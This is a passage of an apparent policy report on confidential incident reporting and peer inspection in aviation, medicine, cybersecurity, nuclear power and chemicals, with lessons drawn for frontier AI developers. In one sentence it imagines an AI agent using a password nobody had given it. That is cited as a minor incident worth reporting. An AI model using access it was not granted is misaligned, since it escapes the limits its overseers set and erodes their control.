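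Developers currently have little guidance. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and in 2026 they asked for comments on a new version. Until it appears, developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" on whether it would intend to sue. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing, and a slow reply would be of little use to companies that release new models every few months. But in 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about joint work on the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information, so they can move quickly when they consider a danger urgent.

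## Confidential reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

American AI developers have exchanged warnings under a formal agreement for less than two years, and outsiders can see few of the results. Aviation has a much longer public record. On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. They told United, which warned its own pilots but had no means of warning other airlines, according to NASA's paper *ASRS*.

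### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered not to discipline people who reported promptly, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and reckless flying. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the programme received no reports in its first six months.

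Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could fine them or suspend their licences. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces some of the distrust of the agency to an earlier joint study of near collisions. People who had helped to gather the data believed that the FAA had kept it from them and had manipulated or omitted some of it.

The pilots' union said the FAA could not receive the reports, so the FAA turned to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and soon averaged about 400 reports a month. The FAA had offered to waive penalties under both its earlier scheme and NASA's, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the difference in reporting. But the FAA also agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database,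 and the main aviation organisations then encouraged their members to take part.

### How a report becomes a repair

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes an incident on a form, online or by post. A strip on the form carries the person's name and contact details.
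2. NASA checks for crimes and accidents, which the scheme excludes. It sends those reports, with names, to the authorities that investigate them. Two analysts read each report within five working days.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA stamps the identity strip and returns it without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroys the original report.
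5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it. Selected reports go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA learns of the incident some other way, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days.

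Under the original, more generous terms, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end this "blanket immunity" because he thought it obstructed enforcement. Aviation groups objected, and the two sides settled on narrower protection. William Reynard, who later directed NASA's reporting system, thought the compromise had probably saved the system. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he could imagine a scheme succeeding without a promise to waive penalties, but he considered a promise never to use the report as evidence essential.

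People kept filing reports after the FAA narrowed the waiver, and NASA received 106,087 in 2023. The number has grown partly because people can now report online and airlines can forward reports from their own programmes.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in active use. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed the same holding pattern in different directions, and arranged to correct them. NASA can't order such changes, so an alert is useful only if its recipient acts on it.

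Each reporter also gets a response. In Reynard's time, this was a thank-you letter, blank forms and the latest newsletter, sometimes with a personal note from an analyst. He believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

Confidential reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them. If reports of confusing runway signs double in a year, the signs may have got worse, or pilots may have become more likely to report them after a reminder in a newsletter.

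### Airlines pool what they know

In the late 1990s the FAA also began to support reporting programmes inside airlines. Under an agreement between an airline, its pilots' union and the FAA, pilots can report mistakes to the company with limited protection from discipline. In 2017 a crew reported landing on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the pilots' account explained that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew saw only the taxiway lights. Other crews could have made the same mistake.

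If an airline's reporting programme keeps its warnings inside the company, other airlines may not learn of a hazard, as happened in 1974. Most airlines' programmes therefore support sharing their reports with NASA. Since about 2007, the FAA and industry have also pooled data from operators that account for 99% of US airlines' commercial operations.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, uses pooled safety reports to choose safety measures that airlines then adopt voluntarily. For example, airliners carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The reports showed that it sometimes went off when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were learning to ignore it. The team worked out two changes, and reports of false warnings fell.

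The team's original goal was to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported a 73% reduction. The FAA later reported that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

The FAA credits the fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Nobody can say how much each contributed. Almost the whole industry took part, so there is no group of similar airlines that didn't share to compare against. Fatal accidents are also so rare that one crash can change the figures noticeably. Some of the most important measures were also compulsory. In 2000, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to install the improved ground-warning device by 2005.

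The FAA's example suggests that sharing reports made other safety measures work better. Regulators required the device in cockpits, but it protects passengers only if pilots trust it, and the pooled reports showed that some no longer did. Sharing probably accounts for many fixes of this kind, but not for the whole 83%.

The FAA's regulatory powers also back up the voluntary measures. Its inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that the team identified, and may watch the airline more closely if it has not. The FAA can even revoke an airline's right to operate. An AI developer that ignores a warning from the Frontier Model Forum faces no comparable scrutiny or sanction.

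### What the system missed at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so before the first crash most pilots didn't know it existed and could hardly have reported it to NASA's confidential reporting system.

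The FAA lets manufacturers' employees check and approve parts of a design on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire, but Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

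A House of Representatives committee published these figures in 2020, after an 18-month investigation. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had called the result "catastrophic". At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In 2021, the transportation department's inspector general concluded that FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS when they certified the aircraft.

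Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Closer attention to MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Warnings also failed after the aircraft entered service. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight, and the crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Their written report left out important symptoms, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

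Neither crash counts in the American fatality figures, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft. The figures therefore measure how safely American airlines operate, and are weak evidence of how honestly a manufacturer deals with its regulator. In 2020 Congress continued to let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but it barred manufacturers from interfering with those employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

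### Hospitals copy the model

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine called for a national system for learning from medical errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created patient safety organisations. These are private bodies that meet federal criteria and analyse errors and near misses for the hospitals that choose to work with them. The analysis a hospital prepares for such an organisation is generally confidential, and patients' lawyers usually can't obtain it. This protection doesn't cover patients' medical records. The organisations can also send data to a national database through a contractor that removes identities.

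*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, estimates that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. The estimate is based on replies from 474 of 600 randomly sampled hospitals. Of the hospitals that worked with one, 97% found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped to prevent harm. One hospital found and dealt with a faulty medical device after a warning from its organisation.

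Many participants valued confidential meetings at which staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. One organisation said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them. It said hospitals that hesitate to submit a written report "will talk in a protected environment".

These are the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to take part, and the inspector general did not check them. Among hospitals that stayed out, 97% said the programme duplicated other safety work, and nearly three-quarters cited doubts about its legal protection. They had some reason for doubt, because the supreme courts of Kentucky in 2014 and Florida in 2017 had ruled that the Act did not protect certain reports that state law required hospitals to produce.

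The national database did much worse than the individual organisations. Its public website opened in 2019, 14 years after the Act. The database accepts data only in a standard format, and 42% of the organisations that replied neither collected data in that format nor could convert their data to it. Organisations that did use the format had trouble fitting events into it. One classed as many as 80% of its events as "other", a label too broad for analysts to find patterns in.

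A second review, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), found little improvement. In 2022, only three of the 44 patient safety organisations that said they worked with hospitals sent data to the national database. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation alone collects 500,000 a year. Submitting data costs the organisations money, and they gained little from the database's broad statistics. Some hospitals also feared that HHS would use the reports to punish them.

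Among hospitalised patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, 27% suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Any national benefit from the organisations was too small to stand out in these figures, although harm might have risen without them.

In medicine, an error often has a victim who may want an explanation or compensation, a problem NASA's scheme avoids by excluding accidents. Patient advocates told the inspector general that hospitals might be reporting some events just to keep information about them from patients and families. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them, but hospitals fear lawsuits from patients, which no federal agency can promise to prevent.

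### Cybersecurity and the law that keeps expiring

Companies in many industries warn each other about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres, which a presidential directive encouraged in 1998. Banks opened one of the first in 1999. A bank under attack can send the centre technical details, such as the attacker's internet address, and the centre can remove the bank's name before warning the others. Rival banks, like AI developers, cooperate because they face the same attackers.

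The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing details of cyber threats if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also limits how regulators can use what a company discloses. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free automated system that collects threat details and distributes them to participants.

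Far more organisations wanted to receive information from this system than to contribute. In 2018 a department official told the news site Nextgov that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending information, while about 190 had signed up to receive it. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that participation had grown but that the information often lacked the context companies needed to act on it. The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the amount of shared information fell by 93%, largely because one major contributor withdrew.

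This looks like free riding, but companies may also have thought contributing was pointless. An attacker can change an internet address within hours, so a list of old addresses with no explanation is not much help. The figures also cover only the government's system, and companies may share far more through their industry centres or directly with people they know.

The law's protection has become unreliable as well. The law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will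 not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

This dispute affects AI developers because the law's antitrust exemption may cover some of the warnings they exchange. Congress renews the law for only a few months at a time, so a company can hardly rely on its protection when setting up a permanent channel for these warnings.

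### What AI developers could copy

A frontier developer resembles a hospital more than a pilot, because it faces few regulatory penalties that could be waived and probably worries more about lawsuits and bad publicity. Protecting the developer's reports would require a lasting federal statute that state courts could not easily narrow.

Finding a trusted recipient should be easier. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers, so it may suit a company that wants to warn its rivals, but not an engineer who wants to report her employer's mistake. A public research body without enforcement powers would have a role closer to NASA's. It would also need experts who could explain what a report meant and tell the reporter what happened next, because hospitals and cybersecurity firms lost interest when they got little useful information back.

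The small number of AI developers is a harder problem. NASA receives about 2,000 reports a week, many of them about the same airports and types of aircraft. Reynard's analysts found that reports that seemed trivial alone could together reveal a serious fault. If half a dozen AI companies reported only their most serious incidents, analysts would have too few cases to compare.

Reports from individual engineers about minor failures would give analysts more data. An engineer might describe an agent that used a password nobody had given it, or a monitoring system that a colleague had switched off overnight. But she would need protection from her employer, and California's whistleblower law would rarely provide it for failures this small.

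## Peer inspection in nuclear power

Confidential reporting fails when nobody chooses to report. Peer inspection depends less on volunteers because engineers from other companies examine each plant themselves. American nuclear plants adopted it after an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. On 28 March 1979, the equivalent valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

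### Why the utilities agreed to it

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended stricter federal rules, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose directors are mainly utilities' chief executives.

The utilities agreed to peer inspection because they were, in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the regulator against all the others, so every owner depended on its neighbours' competence. In Rees's account, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident, and afterwards the industry united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The National Commission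 on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) drew on Rees's book in *Changing Business as Usual*, which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

When an accident at one nuclear plant would harm every owner, the others have a reason to intervene if one is careless. In a hypothetical case, an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 utilities $2 billion, and one utility could remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident by spending $5 million on repairs. The repairs would save that utility only an expected $2 million, so it has no financial reason to make them. But they would save the other 25 an expected $50 million in total, so those utilities have a good reason to pay for inspectors.

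The utilities also had little to lose by sharing what they knew. In 1979 most of them had a regional monopoly, so a utility that helped another run its reactor better did not lose customers to it.

### What the inspectors do

By 2011 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a team had about 20 members. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other plants for that one inspection. None could work for the utility under inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies struggle to do, so it could hire people who knew as much as the staff they were inspecting.

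The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. On site, it watched people work and observed how operators handled simulated emergencies. INPO discourages checklists because they encourage plants to do only what is listed. It sets objectives above the legal minimum and lets the plant decide how to meet them. The plant responds with a list of planned repairs, and INPO posts lessons for other plants on a private website without naming the plant inspected.

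INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the campaign group Public Citizen published findings from an evaluation of Davis-Besse in January 1993. The NRC (1994) told a senator who had asked about the findings that the inspectors had made five criticisms. Some operators had trouble working as a team in simulated emergencies. The plant was slow to report equipment failures to INPO's database, and could not show that its radiation badges were accurate. Many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of past accidents elsewhere, and the plant did not test new workers' practical skills well enough. INPO considered none of these problems serious enough to include in the report's summary, which mentioned only strengths.

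### Grades in a closed room

INPO grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals all the grades.

| Grade | Share of sites around 2010 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Public congratulations at the industry's dinner, and lower insurance premiums |
| 2 | 40–50% | No special consequence |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | Closer attention from INPO; with a 4, the chief executive must explain the plant's problems to the others on the spot |
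| 5 | None since the late 1980s | A shutdown |

In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors in Michigan but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units in Ohio. Peer pressure had made reactor safety part of the chief executive's job. A bad grade is embarrassing, but the other companies may also lend staff to help the struggling plant.

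Sites with good grades also pay less for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to the plant and the cost of lost power, and it may look at INPO's grades when setting its charges. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011. However, the policy covers only the owner's losses, and federal law limits how much an owner must pay the public after an accident.

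### The regulator behind INPO

INPO has no legal authority over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and can fine an owner or close a reactor.

The NRC and INPO keep some distance from each other. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, describes rules that required NRC inspectors stationed at a plant to read INPO's evaluation of it, but barred them from taking a copy or basing regulatory action on it. If INPO had found a significant safety problem, the inspectors had to make sure the utility had told the NRC. In practice this check was unreliable. The NRC supervisor responsible for Davis-Besse had not read the 1993 evaluation, and the NRC found similar lapses at other sites.

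In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back its inspections of how well plants were managed because INPO was doing something similar. It also did not issue about a dozen safety notices over two years because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices, are not public, so plant operators heard of these problems but people living near the plants might not have.

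INPO argues that staff would be less candid if their criticisms became public, and that owners would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. This is plausible, and experience in aviation supports it. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether INPO is strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO has also sometimes spoken for its members. In the 1990s it accused NRC staff of intruding on the management of many plants, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*.

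### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Some employees were asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and meetings, and its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the watchdog group TMIA, quotes a letter in which Pate called standards at the plant "unacceptably low". INPO had counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. Pate told the chairman that nothing would improve until he personally acknowledged the need for change.

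None of this fixed the plant, and on 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO's first warnings, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down both reactors. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order.

INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart and submitted a recovery plan. INPO convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. In its next report, INPO called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the company's president resigned on 3 February 1988 (TMIA, 2019). Several other executives lost their jobs.

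The case convinced other utilities that INPO had real power. But its letters achieved little while the reactors were still earning money. After the NRC's order stopped that income, INPO's judgement helped to determine who would run the company. The NRC could have closed the plant without INPO, but it would have found it harder to say that the managers had to be replaced. INPO could say so because its verdict came from other utilities, which Philadelphia Electric could hardly accuse of hostility to nuclear power.

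### Did INPO make plants safer?

Plants have performed better since INPO began. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% in the three years before 2010. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and that "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. Running time is only a rough guide to safety, though. Frequent breakdowns would lower it, but a plant can postpone repairs for years and still run 90% of the time.

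INPO's supporters also point out that the United States has had no comparable accident since 1979. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such accidents are rare anyway. If each of 100 reactors had a 1-in-5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be a 39% chance of going 47 years without one. If the reactors were ten times safer, the chance would be 91%.

It is harder still to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Nearly every owner joined at the start, so there is no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also became stricter in the same years. By the time of GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985), the NRC had its own inspectors at every plant. It began in-depth inspections of individual safety systems in the mid-1980s, after equipment failed at Davis-Besse, and in 1991 it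 issued a maintenance rule that the industry had resisted. Operators were also gaining experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 MIT study that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work, but that result came from a model, not from a comparison with plants outside INPO.

A better test would check whether plants with poor grades later had more trouble than plants with good ones. The grades are secret, so outsiders can't run this test, but the insurer can. It bases its premiums partly on the grades, which suggests that it thinks they predict losses.

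### What happened when plants were sold

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) has a comparison group but addresses a different question. From the late 1990s, as states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent companies. Price-regulated utilities could usually pass their costs on to customers, whereas the new owners earned the market price for their electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

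Hausman estimated the effect of a sale on safety by measuring the change at the plants that were sold and subtracting the change at the other plants over the same years. She looked at unplanned changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of these improved at the plants that were sold, although incidents are so rare that her estimates are imprecise. Those plants also produced more electricity.

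Hausman suggests that the new owners took better care of their reactors because an unsafe event could force a long shutdown, and shutdowns now cost them profits. She warns that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants, that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that an owner about to retire a plant might stop making repairs.

Her results don't measure how well INPO works. Both groups of plants belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so comparing them cancels out any effect that INPO had on all of them. The results do show that competition need not make companies careless if carelessness stops them from earning money.

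### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the metal. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the acid had eaten through 165 millimetres of carbon steel, leaving only the 6.35-millimetre stainless steel lining. The lining held, but GAO (2004) called the incident the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

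At the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002) that August, the head of the agency's oversight panel said that cracks and corrosion were familiar problems, and that the real cause of the leak was that the plant had let them go "unfettered for years". The owner, FirstEnergy, admitted that its staff had often jumped to conclusions that suited production. In 2006 it also accepted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

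INPO had been inspecting Davis-Besse throughout. A course document from MIT OpenCourseWare reports that the plant had a grade of 1 and concludes that INPO's evaluations were not effective. If the grade is right, the other chief executives may have been applauding Davis-Besse while acid was eating through its reactor lid. INPO's inspectors were supposed to notice when managers put production ahead of safety. INPO's own report on the damage, which leaked to the *New York Times*, blamed managers for doing so and warned that other plants might have the same problem (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*).

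The NRC did no better. It had considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down earlier for inspection, but let it run for several more weeks. It had also paid the plant little attention because others looked worse. An NRC task force found that the damage could have been prevented. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force concluded that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up what they knew from experience at other plants, including two cases of corrosion in 1987.

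A second inspector adds less protection if it makes the same mistake as the first. INPO and the NRC both looked at samples of the plant's work and relied partly on what its managers told them. A plant that ran smoothly and produced a lot of power looked well managed to everyone. The failure shows that a good grade from well-informed peers can be badly wrong. It does not prove that INPO's inspections are useless, since nobody knows how many other problems they have caught.

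### Start-ups that have not joined

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, including those that now compete with each other. But dozens of new companies want to build reactors, often small ones of unusual design, and Camacho reported in April 2026 that several were reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but did not commit, and the other four did not reply or did not answer the question.

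Timing may explain some of this. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and in April many of the newcomers had only designs on paper. INPO had 11 suppliers in its programme and was in contact with 12 more companies. But there is now less time to wait. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that reactors of five designs started a self-sustaining nuclear reaction between June and November.

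The newcomers also have less reason to join than the utilities had in 1979. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that businesses will question anything that doesn't contribute directly to their profits. A utility that loses about $10 million each time a reactor shuts down unexpectedly can see what INPO saves it, but a start-up that has never sold electricity can't. The start-up also has less to lose from an accident, which might bankrupt it but could cost the established owners the income from more than 90 reactors. If it doesn't join, it free rides on the trust that INPO's members have built up.

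The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot compel anyone to join. Its executive vice president, Jeff Place, said there is a "risk to the entire industry" if newcomers do not join. Insurers may provide some pressure to join, since they use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect, but their voluntary code, Responsible Care, began without independent inspections.

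The NRC could also make up for the gap, but under White House direction it is shifting resources from oversight to licensing. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified a plan for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC relied on that argument in 1982, when INPO covered practically the whole industry. If it applies the same argument to companies outside INPO, those companies will get less scrutiny from the government and none from their peers. An adviser to Aalo said the company could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it understood how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

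## A voluntary code in the chemical industry

American chemical companies began to regulate themselves after a far deadlier accident than Three Mile Island. On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people (estimates run from 3,000 to 20,000). Other chemical companies suffered too. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything involving chemicals. Polls showed that most people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said that Dow "could have the best performance in the world" and still be hurt by another company's accident.

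The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt it. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. The code was partly a response to concerns about reputation, but Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the association also hoped to avoid costly government regulation by showing that the industry could police itself.

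### What the code required

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles, such as reporting hazards promptly and considering safety when planning new products. Six codes turned these into more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response and community relations, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), employee health and safety, distribution, and the safe handling of products by suppliers and customers.

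Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. At first no outsider checked these results, whereas INPO sent inspectors to nuclear plants. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that it had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

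The codes also prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent, or using less paper in its offices. A chief executive could therefore honestly report full compliance while the company's plants released as many toxic chemicals as before.

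Members did not always keep even the promises that were easy to check. The code required them to make their safety and environmental policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. By then the association had introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers, but the reviewers did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law.

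### Did members pollute less?

Researchers can test the code's effect on pollution because American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

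Companies that polluted more than others in the same business were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. Large companies, companies with well-known names, and those that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to be members, and all of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that joined after 1990 resembled the existing members, so there was no later influx of dirtier companies.

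After 1990, members reduced their emissions more slowly than other companies did, relative to what was normal for their size and business. This result stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time and so removes the influence of permanent differences between companies, such as a technology that is hard to clean up. But the model's estimate of the effect of membership depends entirely on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. The study therefore provides no evidence that the code helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

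The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement since joining, even if the code had contributed nothing to it. In fact, non-members sped up their reductions after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. This may be because the programme led campaigners and regulators to concentrate on non-members.

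### Separating the code from the companies that joined

A company that finds pollution hard to cut may join a scheme like this for the good publicity. If its emissions then fall slowly, the reason may be its technology, not the scheme. Ideally a researcher would assign membership by lottery, so that members and non-members were alike at the start. Without a lottery, researchers sometimes use an instrumental variable, something that affects how likely a company is to join but has no other effect on the outcome.

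Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly make cleaner. So if plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more or less than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere, membership is the likely cause.

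The method fails if the instrument affects the outcome in some other way. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, the Louisiana plant would improve for reasons unrelated to the code. Statistical tests can detect some invalid instruments but can't prove that an instrument is valid.

The 2013 version of the study covers 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 companies, from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years of reductions.

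The size of the effect is uncertain, because in most versions of the analysis in an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not distinguish the average effect from zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that the code failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse. If it did make pollution worse, one explanation is moral hazard, because managers may have treated joining as a substitute for reducing pollution. Regulators may also have paid less attention to members. The study could not show which of these happened. It would also miss any benefit that spread to non-members, for example if they copied cleaner methods that members had developed.

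### Members had fewer accidents

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year in the raw figures, against 1.12 for other companies. But members tended to own bigger plants in more polluting lines of business, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They used the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law required companies to control whether or not they joined Responsible Care. A company with a high share had to clean up anyway, so it could join at little extra cost and gain the publicity. The equipment that controls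 these pollutants burns or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant, which does little to prevent an explosion inside it.

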